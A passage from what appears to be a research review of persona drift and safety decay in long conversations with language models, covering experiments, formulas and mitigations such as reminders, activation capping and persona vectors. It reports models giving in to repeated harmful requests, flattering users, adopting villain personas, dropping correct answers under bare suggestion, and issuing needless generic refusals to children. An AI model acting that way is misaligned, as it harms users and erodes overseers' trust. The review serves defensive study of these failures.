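In 17 of the 23 models, the gap was at least 0.30 points. The largest was 1.00, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, though the researchers tested that model at only one point. Cohere's Command R7B had a gap of −0.15, which means the session made it slightly more assistant-like. Neither the company nor the use of extended reasoning reliably predicted the gap's size. More recent models differ just as widely. In September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

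The change also depended on the type of question. Across six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 for the coding questions and 0.63 for questions about relationships, such as whether the model and the user were friends, but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" On facts such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. The models still identified themselves much as before, but spoke more like a colleague with tastes and experiences. We would expect this if models have learned that they are AIs more firmly than they have learned how an AI should talk about itself.

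### Drift that starts early and then levels off

The researchers measured four Anthropic models at eight points near the start of the main session. The table shows their drift gaps at six of those points.

| Messages into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
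| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had changed after one message, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th. None of the three then moved much further. Opus 4.1 never developed a gap, but its average score after filler was only 0.88, so it was already talking about its preferences without the session. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session.

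Sonnet 5's gap also did not grow within the 57 sessions. It was 0.04 points larger in the first third of a session than in the last third, and no individual session had a clear upward trend. This is evidence against the persona moving steadily further away with every message.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because at each point the models received only an extract of the session, about 30,000 characters or roughly 5,000 words of ordinary prose. The conversations in *Persistent Personas?* gave models several times as much text. An effect that builds up with context cannot keep growing over 9,000 messages if the model receives only a small part of them. When the researchers gave a model the untruncated text, the change from the start to the end of the session was still only 0.01 points, but the margin of error was about 0.18 either way, so a modest build-up remains possible.

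Sonnet 5 was also a poor choice for detecting growth because it hardly drifted. Its average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.165 when scored by the main judge, Sonnet 4.6. Estimates from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, with a consensus of 0.037. The choice of judge seems to matter less for models with larger gaps. When Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored the same 250 answers, Haiku 4.5's gap was 0.90 on Sonnet 4.6's scores and 0.82 on GPT-5's.

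### Could early saturation rescue accumulation?

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the probability of a new persona rises quickly around the transition point and then levels off. If the transition came within the first few messages, later measurements would show a flat line even though evidence was still accumulating.

An example with invented values shows that this is possible. If the odds start at about 20 to one in favour of an Assistant that denies having preferences (b = −3), with γ still at 1 and α at 0.5, the transition comes at nine messages. The probability of the more personal manner is 0.12 after one message, 0.32 after five, 0.88 after 25 and above 0.99 after 100. If the complete change is worth 0.8 points, the predicted gaps at those lengths are 0.10, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.80. These fit Sonnet 4.6's gaps of 0.04, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.72, each of which is uncertain by more than 0.4 points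 in either direction.

Sonnet 4.5 is harder to fit, because a single message would have to outweigh the whole starting belief. That is possible, since one example was enough to produce villainous answers from GPT-4.1 in the Terminator experiment. But a model that responded mainly to the latest few messages would produce the same early rise and flat line, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two explanations.

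Once the gap had settled, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.67 after the real session, far above the bottom of the scale, so it did not give a wholly personal answer every time. This fits Arora and colleagues' version of the theory, in which behaviour levels off at the rate typical of the new persona. For example, a model playing a working colleague may have a favourite language and still admit to being a program.

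*ContextEcho* also tested what kind of text was responsible. Shuffling a real session changed Sonnet 5's gap by about 0.02 points, and replacing the session with an unrelated one changed the gap by about 0.01. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This agrees with the prediction that the order of examples should matter little, and it suggests that the model responded to the kind of text it was reading. It counts against explanations that depend on gradual development, such as a working relationship that becomes warmer. However, Sonnet 5's overall gap was small, so there was little effect for shuffling to remove.

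Real sessions lowered Sonnet 5's score by 0.68 points compared with an empty chat, but by only 0.20 compared with meaningless filler. Filler alone therefore produced about 70% of the drop. This is a problem for in-context inference, which predicts that text equally probable under both personas should have no effect. On its face, the result favours an effect of length, though pages of nonsense may not be neutral, because people rarely open a chat with an assistant that way.

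Accumulation can therefore still explain the drift if its effect saturates. But if that happens by the 25th message, the next several thousand messages cannot explain why a model gets worse late in a session. A short reminder late in the session also restored assistant-like answers in nearly all the models. A large accumulated total should have made that difficult, unless a direct instruction carries exceptional weight.

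Researchers could distinguish saturation from a response to recent text by adding the same stretch of neutral text after 25, 100 or 1,000 messages of real work. The personal manner should last longer after the longer sessions if evidence accumulates, but disappear equally fast after all three if only recent text matters.

### What happens when the application shortens the context

Compaction, in which the application replaces earlier turns with a summary, did not reliably reset the persona in the main session of *ContextEcho*. The researchers compared the gap before and after five compactions in four Anthropic models, and it rose about as often as it fell. Across the larger set of 169 such comparisons, the average change was −0.03 points, which was within the margin of error.

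The timing makes this hard to interpret. In the main session, the researchers took the later measurement 100 messages after the compaction, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had originally drifted within 25 messages. The summary could have fully restored the Assistant's usual manner, and the work that followed could have undone it before the measurement. Asking the questions right after the summary, before any new work, would show whether this happened.

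The result also does not show how firmly a model holds the persona after a compaction. The coin experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this firmness could change even if the model's answers do not.

For a developer, it makes no practical difference whether the changed manner survived the summary or came back afterward. If the gap is still there 100 messages after a compaction, the user will see that manner for most of the session.

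### Another model's words, and tone more than harm

The main session was a recording of Sonnet 4.5, so the other 22 models read another model's work. This removes the feedback loop described in the previous section, because the transcript stayed the same whatever the tested model would have written. A model that hedged more than Sonnet 4.5 might have kept its own session assistant-like, while one that hedged less might have drifted further. *Persistent Personas?* is better evidence of how models drift in their own sessions, since each model continued from its own replies.

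The transcript's origin seems to have mattered in a test of formatting. When asked for one command with no introduction or explanation, the four Anthropic models typically wrote two to eight times as much after the main session as after filler. Models from other companies did not show this effect. Opus 4.1 had the largest increase of the four, even though it had no gap on the identity questions. A model can pass a test of how it talks about itself and still have changed in other ways.

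Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models close to the Assistant. That doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because the two studies measured different things. *ContextEcho* steered Qwen3-32B's activations back towards the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis, but the model's answers to the identity questions did not become more assistant-like. A model could stay helpful and professional by one measure while becoming chattier by the other.

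An assistant that says it likes Python is not dangerous, and the researchers warn against using their scores to rank models by safety. Harmful behaviour may also not appear as quickly as the personal manner did. The odds against that manner were only 20 to one in the worked example, and post-training probably makes a model far less likely to encourage self-harm than to name a favourite language. On the accumulation account, a change that needs much more evidence should come much later, if at all. Researchers could test this by asking the discarded copies safety questions, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with their prefixes.

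## Other explanations: length, fading instructions and user pressure

In *ContextEcho*, meaningless filler accounted for most of the change in how Claude Sonnet 5 talked about itself, so in-context inference probably explains only part of what happens in long contexts. Competing explanations are the amount of text, the fading of early instructions, and pressure from the user, and each has experimental support.

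### Damage from length alone

Context rot could weaken a model's safety along with its other abilities, since a model has to recognise a request as harmful in order to refuse it.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine. They gave four models harmful and harmless tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

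When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract says it fell to about 10%, while the results section says it fell by half. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths and more near its context limit, while GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not become more dangerous in this test, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. An agent that gives up because it is confused can look much like one that refuses out of caution, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

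Other researchers found in 2025 that irrelevant text could weaken a model's safety, which is hard to read as evidence for any persona.

Length explains these results better than in-context inference does. Grok 4 Fast deteriorated between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens whatever the padding was. The type of padding did matter for GPT-4.1 nano, which did best on the harmful tasks with fiction as padding and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Those descriptions presumably made it less clear what the user wanted, but that concerns the task rather than the speaker. One model might also treat random tokens as a sign of an attack and another as a sign of a malfunction, but without a separate measure of what each model inferred, that explanation would fit any result.

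Length is a poor explanation for changes that appear after only a little text. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six short facts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its manner within five messages of a coding session. The padding study also found less damage when the padding came before the task, which is closer to a real chat, where the latest request comes last.

### Instructions that fade

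To write each token, a language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to 1. If the model spread them evenly, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t more tokens would receive a share that shrinks as the conversation grows:

share = P / (P + t)

The best-known evidence that instructions fade comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds with different system prompts. For example, one copy had to reply in French and the other had to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt. Across 200 conversations, the models gradually followed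 their own instructions less and began to follow their partner's.

Li and colleagues then measured how much attention the system prompt received in a smaller model from the same family. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If the growing text had diluted attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly. In their simplified mathematical account, the model's own words keep its internal states within a narrow range set by the prompt, while the user's words widen that range. They present attention decay as a hypothesis about what causes the drift, since they had shown only that the two occur together.

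Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from s to s^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights so that the total stays the same. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as two alternatives did. One of these, repeating the system prompt during the conversation, worked better in later rounds but used up much of the context window.

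Fading instructions explain why a model would stop replying in French, but not why it would start to sound joyful. The model's attention might have shifted from the prompt to the partner's messages, or the model might have inferred that it was taking part in a joyful exchange.

More seriously, the theory doesn't explain why models drift away from the Assistant persona, which comes mainly from post-training rather than from an instruction that can fade. When a system prompt loses its influence, the model should return to the Assistant, as the models playing assigned characters in *Persistent Personas?* did. But the models that Lu and colleagues tested had no system prompt in their main conversations, and they still moved away from the Assistant when users discussed their own emotions or the nature of AI.

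### What later work supports and revises

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured fading more directly by giving models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so that any remaining difference in their internal states had to come from the prompt. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. The difference also shrank in untrained networks, but more slowly outside the first layers, so both the networks' design and their training contribute to fading.

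When Xiang increased attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution, the fading stopped in models at an early stage of training. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation. However, attention weights can be a misleading guide to influence, because trained models often attend heavily to tokens that carry no information about the prompt.

Xiang also tested a boost to the model's attention to the instruction that grew with the length of the conversation. It tended to improve instruction-following, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. The benefit therefore seems to come from increased attention to the instruction, whether or not the instruction's influence has declined. This makes the success of split-softmax weaker evidence for fading.

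Fading and in-context inference can also occur together. Xiang kept the later text the same for both prompts, but in a real chat the system prompt shapes the replies, which then stay in the context. The direct influence of an instruction to play a vampire may fade while the replies written as the vampire remain as evidence of the persona. This could be why the characters in *Persistent Personas?* lasted longer in interviews about themselves than in routine tasks, where their replies showed less of the character.

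*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer studies in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer, and in which models returned to their default way of responding. These results confirm the pattern that Li and colleagues found, but they don't establish its cause.

The decline may not continue indefinitely. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared the word probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. In one test, a model had to write exactly three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal. The gap between each model and the reference fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. Reminders of the goal usually reduced the gap, and for Llama 3.1 8B the estimated stable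 level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders.

Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls models back, because large gaps tended to shrink on the next turn. Random variation would produce the same pattern, since a very high measurement is usually followed by a lower one. The conversations were also short, with eight turns in the bullet-point test. Still, a gap that levels off early is consistent with instructions fading fastest at the start, and with evidence from the conversation soon reaching its full effect.

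### Persistent requests

If pressure is the cause, a model gives in because the user keeps asking. Post-training may contribute by rewarding agreeable answers. Researchers call the tendency to give such answers sycophancy.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate safety classifier judged every reply.

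Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and request. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st. The study calls the 51st reply a depth of 101 because it counts messages from both sides.

Repeated chances to fail do not fully explain this decline. A model with a fixed 10% chance of an unsafe reply would probably produce one eventually, but 90% of its replies would still be safe at every stage. Here the later replies were less safe than the earlier ones, so something in the conversation had changed the model's behaviour.

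The researchers don't blame length alone, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies all changed together. They suggest that earlier concessions may make later ones more likely, as in-context inference also predicts. They could have separated the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's concessions by replacing each unsafe reply with a refusal before continuing the conversation. If the user's persistence is enough on its own, the model should still give in.

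Most of the change came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies fell from 90% to 46% over the first five exchanges, then to 28% over the next 45. In log-odds, those are drops of about 2.4 and 0.8. Bigelow and colleagues' formula can fit these three points if α, the discount for repetition, is about 0.88, much steeper than the 0.5 in the earlier worked example. A steep discount is plausible because repeated requests for the same thing overlap heavily. But a model whose rate of giving in simply levelled off would produce similar numbers.

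### Suggestions without insistence

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a much milder form of pressure in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and asked 17 models to choose between a wrong answer and "None of the above". If a model correctly chose "None of the above", the user suggested another wrong answer and asked whether the model wanted to stick or switch, without giving any argument for switching.

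GPT-5.2 rejected every wrong answer 69.5% of the time on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 49.0% of the time on harder cases from medical journals. The averages for all 17 models were 25.0% and 19.8%. The paper also reports that abstention on the licensing questions was an average of 32.4 percentage points lower than when the models saw all the options at once. However, the baseline figures in its table come from a different test, in which the right answer was available, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

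Models were better at keeping a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.2 answered 90.5% of the licensing questions correctly when all the options appeared together, and kept the right answer on 89.8% when the wrong options appeared one at a time. The average for all models fell more, from 57.4% to 41.0%.

Unlike the study of persistent requests, this test ended as soon as a model switched, so some of the decline would occur even if the chance of switching stayed the same throughout. A model with a 10% chance of switching at each suggestion would get through three suggestions without switching only 73% of the time.

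A further test checked whether models could tell good suggestions from bad ones after a correct abstention. On the journal cases, the models accepted them at these rates:

| Model | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Guo and colleagues call the last pattern blind switching and suspect that it comes from training models to please users. The models might also be inferring from the user's suggestion that their first answer was wrong. When a teacher responds to an answer by offering another option, the first answer is often wrong, and most exam questions have a right answer among the options. This would be a kind of in-context inference, but about the answer the user expects, with no change of persona. Under either explanation, a model that accepts right and wrong suggestions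 equally often is making little use of its medical knowledge.

Models can also become less reliable when nobody suggests a wrong answer. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues studied conversations in which a task arrives in pieces. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, models make premature assumptions when they lack information, and these compound over later turns. For example, if a user asks for a weekend itinerary and mentions only in the third message that they use a wheelchair, a model that has already planned a walking tour may adjust the tour instead of starting again. The model's earlier replies shape its later ones, as they do when a persona reinforces itself, but here they preserve a bad plan rather than a persona.

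### Children's follow-up questions

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) examined conversations with simulated children aged 7 to 11. A language model played the child and asked five questions in each of 100 scenarios. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age.

Scores fell mainly in conversations about sensitive topics, though the topics with the largest declines varied between models. When Llama 3.3 70B was not told the child's age, its score fell by an average of 0.57 points per turn in conversations about family and relationships but rose by 0.03 in harmless ones. Stronger models were much steadier, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.20 points per turn in conversations about self-harm. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly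 change the rate of decline.

Every conversation had five questions, so the number of turns cannot explain the difference between topics. But the simulated children had goals, such as gradually drawing out an explanation unsuitable for their age, so later questions in sensitive conversations may have been harder to answer well.

The replies also got worse in an unusual way. Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to more generic refusals and less emotional support, particularly in the Llama models, rather than to a general increase in harmful content. For Llama 3.3 70B, the emotional support score fell about five times as fast as the safety score. We would expect fewer refusals from a model giving in to pressure, and more warmth from one turning into a loyal friend. These models may instead have treated the earlier questions as evidence that the conversation was risky, and responded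 with caution but little tact. Some smaller models, including Qwen 3 8B, also became less safe.

### Which observations separate the explanations?

The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, predicts the main observations.

| Observation | Length | Fading instructions | Pressure | In-context inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens change refusal rates | Yes | Possibly, if they dilute the instructions | No | No |
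| A few harmless facts lead to a villain's answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Models with no system prompt leave the Assistant persona in emotional chats | No | No | If the user pushes | Yes |
| Assigned villains return to the Assistant during routine tasks | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe replies become rarer under repeated requests | Possibly | Only for rules in the system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Models abandon a correct abstention after a bare suggestion | No | No | Yes | Only as inference about the answer |
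| Sensitive chats get worse while harmless ones with as many turns do not | No | No | If the user pushes harder | Possibly |

The experiments with random tokens and biographical facts separate the explanations best, because each changes little besides the factor it tests. Random tokens contain no argument and no recognisable speaker, so their effect is good evidence that length does some damage. The biographical facts are short and put no pressure on the model, so inference is the only one of the four explanations that predicts their effect, whether the model takes on the character or infers that the user wants a role-play. The chats with no system prompt rule out fading instructions as a general explanation.

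The results for assigned villains, repeated requests and reminders fit several explanations. Studies that only show a model getting worse over time cannot separate these explanations, however long the conversations are.

User pressure is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out in the cases that matter most for safety. For example, in the conversation where Qwen began praising a simulated user as a pioneer, the user kept rejecting its cautious answers. In the working sessions of *ContextEcho*, people were mostly trying to get code written, yet some models still began to talk about themselves more like colleagues. But the change was mainly in tone, so it does not show whether inference from context can weaken a model's caution without pressure.

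## Methods that hold the Assistant persona in place

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of another persona over the Assistant are a·m + b + γN^(1−α). Developers could act on each term to keep a model in the Assistant persona. They can change the evidence by adding text that fits the Assistant or removing text that does not. They can steer the activations, which changes m. Or they can retrain the model to favour the Assistant more strongly from the start (b) or to give less weight to contrary examples (γ).

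A method can work without confirming the theory behind it. For instance, a reminder adds evidence for the Assistant persona, but it also repeats an instruction whose influence may have weakened, so either effect could explain why it works.

### Adding evidence with a reminder

The easiest way to add evidence is to insert a short exchange, called an anchor, into the context. The anchor in *ContextEcho* is about 78 tokens long and consists of two user messages with scripted replies. In the first message, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no "relational opinions about the user". In the second, the user asks for a one-line computer command with no introduction, and the scripted reply supplies the command.

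The researchers inserted the anchor once, after part of a real working session, and then asked their five coding questions about the model itself. In nearly all the models, the scores rose close to 3, the most assistant-like score possible.

With the anchor, both models answered more impersonally than they had even after filler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the session and 3.00 with the anchor. Claude Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, went from 0.93 to 2.77. The anchor's wording also comes close to dictating the answers, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences is unlikely to name the kind of code it finds most beautiful.

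To measure how much the anchor's content mattered, the researchers replaced it with exchanges with the same structure on other subjects, such as converting two kilometres to metres. They tested these placebos on Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Text inserted | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
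| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

Any brief, orderly exchange therefore raised the score by about 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the anchor raised it by a further 0.75 to 1 point. In a separate test, the content of the exchange made no measurable difference. The researchers asked Sonnet 5 for output in exact formats that the anchor had not demonstrated, such as a small data table with a fixed header. It complied 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the unit conversions.

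So part of the effect is a general reset of tone. In-context inference can explain this, because terse, businesslike replies fit the Assistant better than they fit a chatty colleague. Simple imitation of the latest exchange would explain it equally well.

The size of the effect is harder to explain with the formula. Suppose, as in the earlier coding example, that b is −3, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and that 100 messages have favoured the more personal manner. Two exchanges that fit the Assistant would lower the log-odds only from 7.0 to 6.7. To bring the odds back to even, they would together need the weight of 60 to 70 ordinary messages. An explicit statement about who is speaking might carry that much weight, but a unit conversion contains no such statement and still closed almost a third of the distance to the maximum score. Recent text probably counts for more than the formula allows.

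Recency cannot be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5's score stayed near the maximum when the questions came about 100 messages after the anchor. The effect of restating the session's original goal wore off over the same distance. The anchor's effect on output formats also faded, with compliance falling from 95.0% to 85.4%. The anchor may reset the tone, an effect that soon wears off, and also give an instruction that the model keeps following while the instruction remains in the context.

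The reminder's position also made some difference. Scores in four Anthropic models were 0.15 to 0.43 points lower when the researchers put the same identity statement in the system prompt instead of a recent user message. This fits the idea that early instructions lose influence as a conversation goes on, as does the success of split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention.

### When to send a reminder, and what to put in it

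Developers could insert reminders on a fixed schedule or only after a model has drifted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared these options in September 2026, using an assigned character instead of the Assistant. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total of 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

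The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- **The full description of the student** slowed the decline by 35% to 38%.
- **A two-sentence request to remember the persona** slowed it by 22% to 27%.
- **An instruction about particular symptoms** slowed it by 87%. A separate model wrote this instruction after comparing the latest rating for each symptom with the first.

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule, and it did not reduce the number of reminders. The fixed schedule used three per conversation, while the drift-triggered versions of the first two kinds typically used four or five.

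The 87% figure should be read with some caution, because the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the raters scored. A student who fidgets when instructed to may score well without being more convincing overall. Still, it makes sense that a specific correction would work better than a general one.

The researchers kept each reminder in the context only while the model wrote its next reply, then removed the reminder and left the reply. If models infer their persona from their own replies, an in-character reply should have helped keep the student in character after the reminder was gone. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about five points on average between ratings when there was no reminder, and hardly changed when there was one. That looks more like an instruction losing its effect once removed than like in-character replies building up as evidence. However, the average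 without reminders includes the steep decline before the first reminder, so the comparison is rough.

The results may also understate how well reminders can hold the Assistant persona in place. Post-training makes the model more likely to play the Assistant than a distractible student, so a reminder to play the student has to overcome that tendency, while a reminder to be the Assistant reinforces it. This may be why a single anchor had such a large effect in *ContextEcho*.

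### Fresh starts and safety summaries

Starting a new chat removes all the accumulated evidence, so the model should be as likely to play the Assistant as it was at the start of the old one. But every explanation of the persona shift predicts this, because a new chat is also short, has a fresh system prompt and contains no earlier pressure. If a new chat restores the Assistant, that therefore doesn't support one explanation over the others.

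It can also remove the model's reasons for caution. A user who mentioned suicide yesterday and asks today about the dose of a common medicine may get an ordinary answer, because the model no longer has the earlier message.

OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to deal with this problem. A model trained in safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

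In the company's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the changes improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvement was 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, the practical importance of these figures is uncertain. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

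In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could make a model treat someone with needless caution for days. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

Safety summaries add evidence about the user without having to carry over the model's own earlier replies, which is a good combination on the inference account. If a chatbot has spent a hundred messages acting as someone's only friend, a new chat with a note about the person's distress would remove the evidence that the model is playing a friend and keep the evidence that it should be cautious. OpenAI's results show that such information leads to safer replies, but the company did not measure persona, so the results don't show whether leaving out the earlier replies removes the friend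 persona. Ordinary compaction does not separate the two kinds of evidence, which may be one reason it failed to reset models reliably in *ContextEcho*.

### Capping the activations

Activation capping leaves the context alone and changes how the model processes it. The researchers who mapped the Assistant Axis developed the method to steer a model only when its activations fall too low on that axis. At each token, capping changes the activations h as follows:

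h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations onto it, and τ is the lowest projection the method allows. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 10, the projection is 7 and v has a length of 1, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v and the projection rises to 10. The part of the activations perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

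To choose τ, the researchers examined the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some from models playing roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The 25th percentile is close to the default Assistant's average. Many ordinary replies must fall below that average, so capping probably adjusts them as well as replies that have drifted.

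Capping needed to cover more than one layer of the network. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that assigned a compliant character. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But such prompts usually worked before capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after it. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

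Capping sets a floor on the model's position along the Assistant Axis, whereas ordinary steering only delays the transition to another persona. If a model's belief about its persona lay entirely along this axis, the floor should prevent the transition however long the conversation became. The persona prompts were too short to test this. Steering along the axis in *ContextEcho* also did not make the model's answers about itself more assistant-like, which is a reason to doubt that the axis captures the whole persona.

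Capping cannot identify what caused the activations to drift away from the Assistant, because a floor would counteract the drift whether it came from a user's pressure, the length of the conversation, or something else.

### Editing the record of earlier replies

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, came closer to testing the cause. As a model reads or writes each token, it stores some intermediate results that its attention mechanism retrieves when it writes later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious, then shifted the stored results for the model's own replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They left the text of the conversation and the stored results for the user's messages unchanged.

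When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. On twelve other questions, the average score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

This supports an important claim of the inference account, that a model's earlier replies help determine its present persona. The user's words were the same in both versions, so pressure alone cannot explain the difference. But the edit is also a form of steering, since each new reply draws on the stored results. It might have changed the answers even in a model that normally relied little on its earlier replies. Beckmann and Butlin call the findings preliminary.

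In a second experiment, they capped the activations only while the model was writing. This barely changed its position on the axis while it read the user's messages. They suggest that a model uses the axis to represent the user while reading and to set its own persona while writing. If so, a monitoring tool should measure only the replies, because a low projection during a user's message may reflect the user's state rather than the model's. Capping at every token, as the original researchers did, could also interfere with how the model represents the user, which would matter most when the user is in distress.

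### Persona vectors

The Assistant Axis gives a single measure of how Assistant-like a model is, while a persona vector is a direction in the model's activations for one trait. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team found each vector by comparing a model's activations when prompted to show a trait with its activations when prompted to suppress it. The team concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts).

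For monitoring, separate vectors could be more informative than the axis. A falling projection on the axis might mean the model is writing a ghost story, while a rising sycophancy score would suggest it has started to flatter the user. Chen and colleagues used their vectors to predict and control personality changes from narrow training, which is a different task from following a chat turn by turn.

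Developers can also subtract a persona vector while the model writes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Subtraction usually reduced the trait score to less than 6% and kept the text coherent. But the strongest steering against hallucination reduced Llama 3.1 8B's coherence score to 40%.

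Preventative steering applies the vector during training instead. Suppose a developer has to train a model on useful data that contains a lot of flattery. If the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the activations during training, the model already produces flattery, so training does not have to build the habit into the weights. The developer removes the vector after training.

Tang and colleagues found that this worked only in part. Training on data with the unwanted traits had raised the models' trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, the scores were still 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, but the models' willingness to answer harmful requests changed, sometimes dramatically:

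| Model and trait | Harmful requests answered without steering | With the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% |

The large apparent gain in safety in the first three rows may mostly be the steering undoing earlier damage, because training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals. For sycophancy, different safety tests gave conflicting results in every model. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the small changes are especially uncertain.

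If traits belong to whole characters, changing one trait should affect others, so a model that invents fewer facts might also refuse more harmful requests. The hallucination results fit this version of the persona account, but the sycophancy results give it little support.

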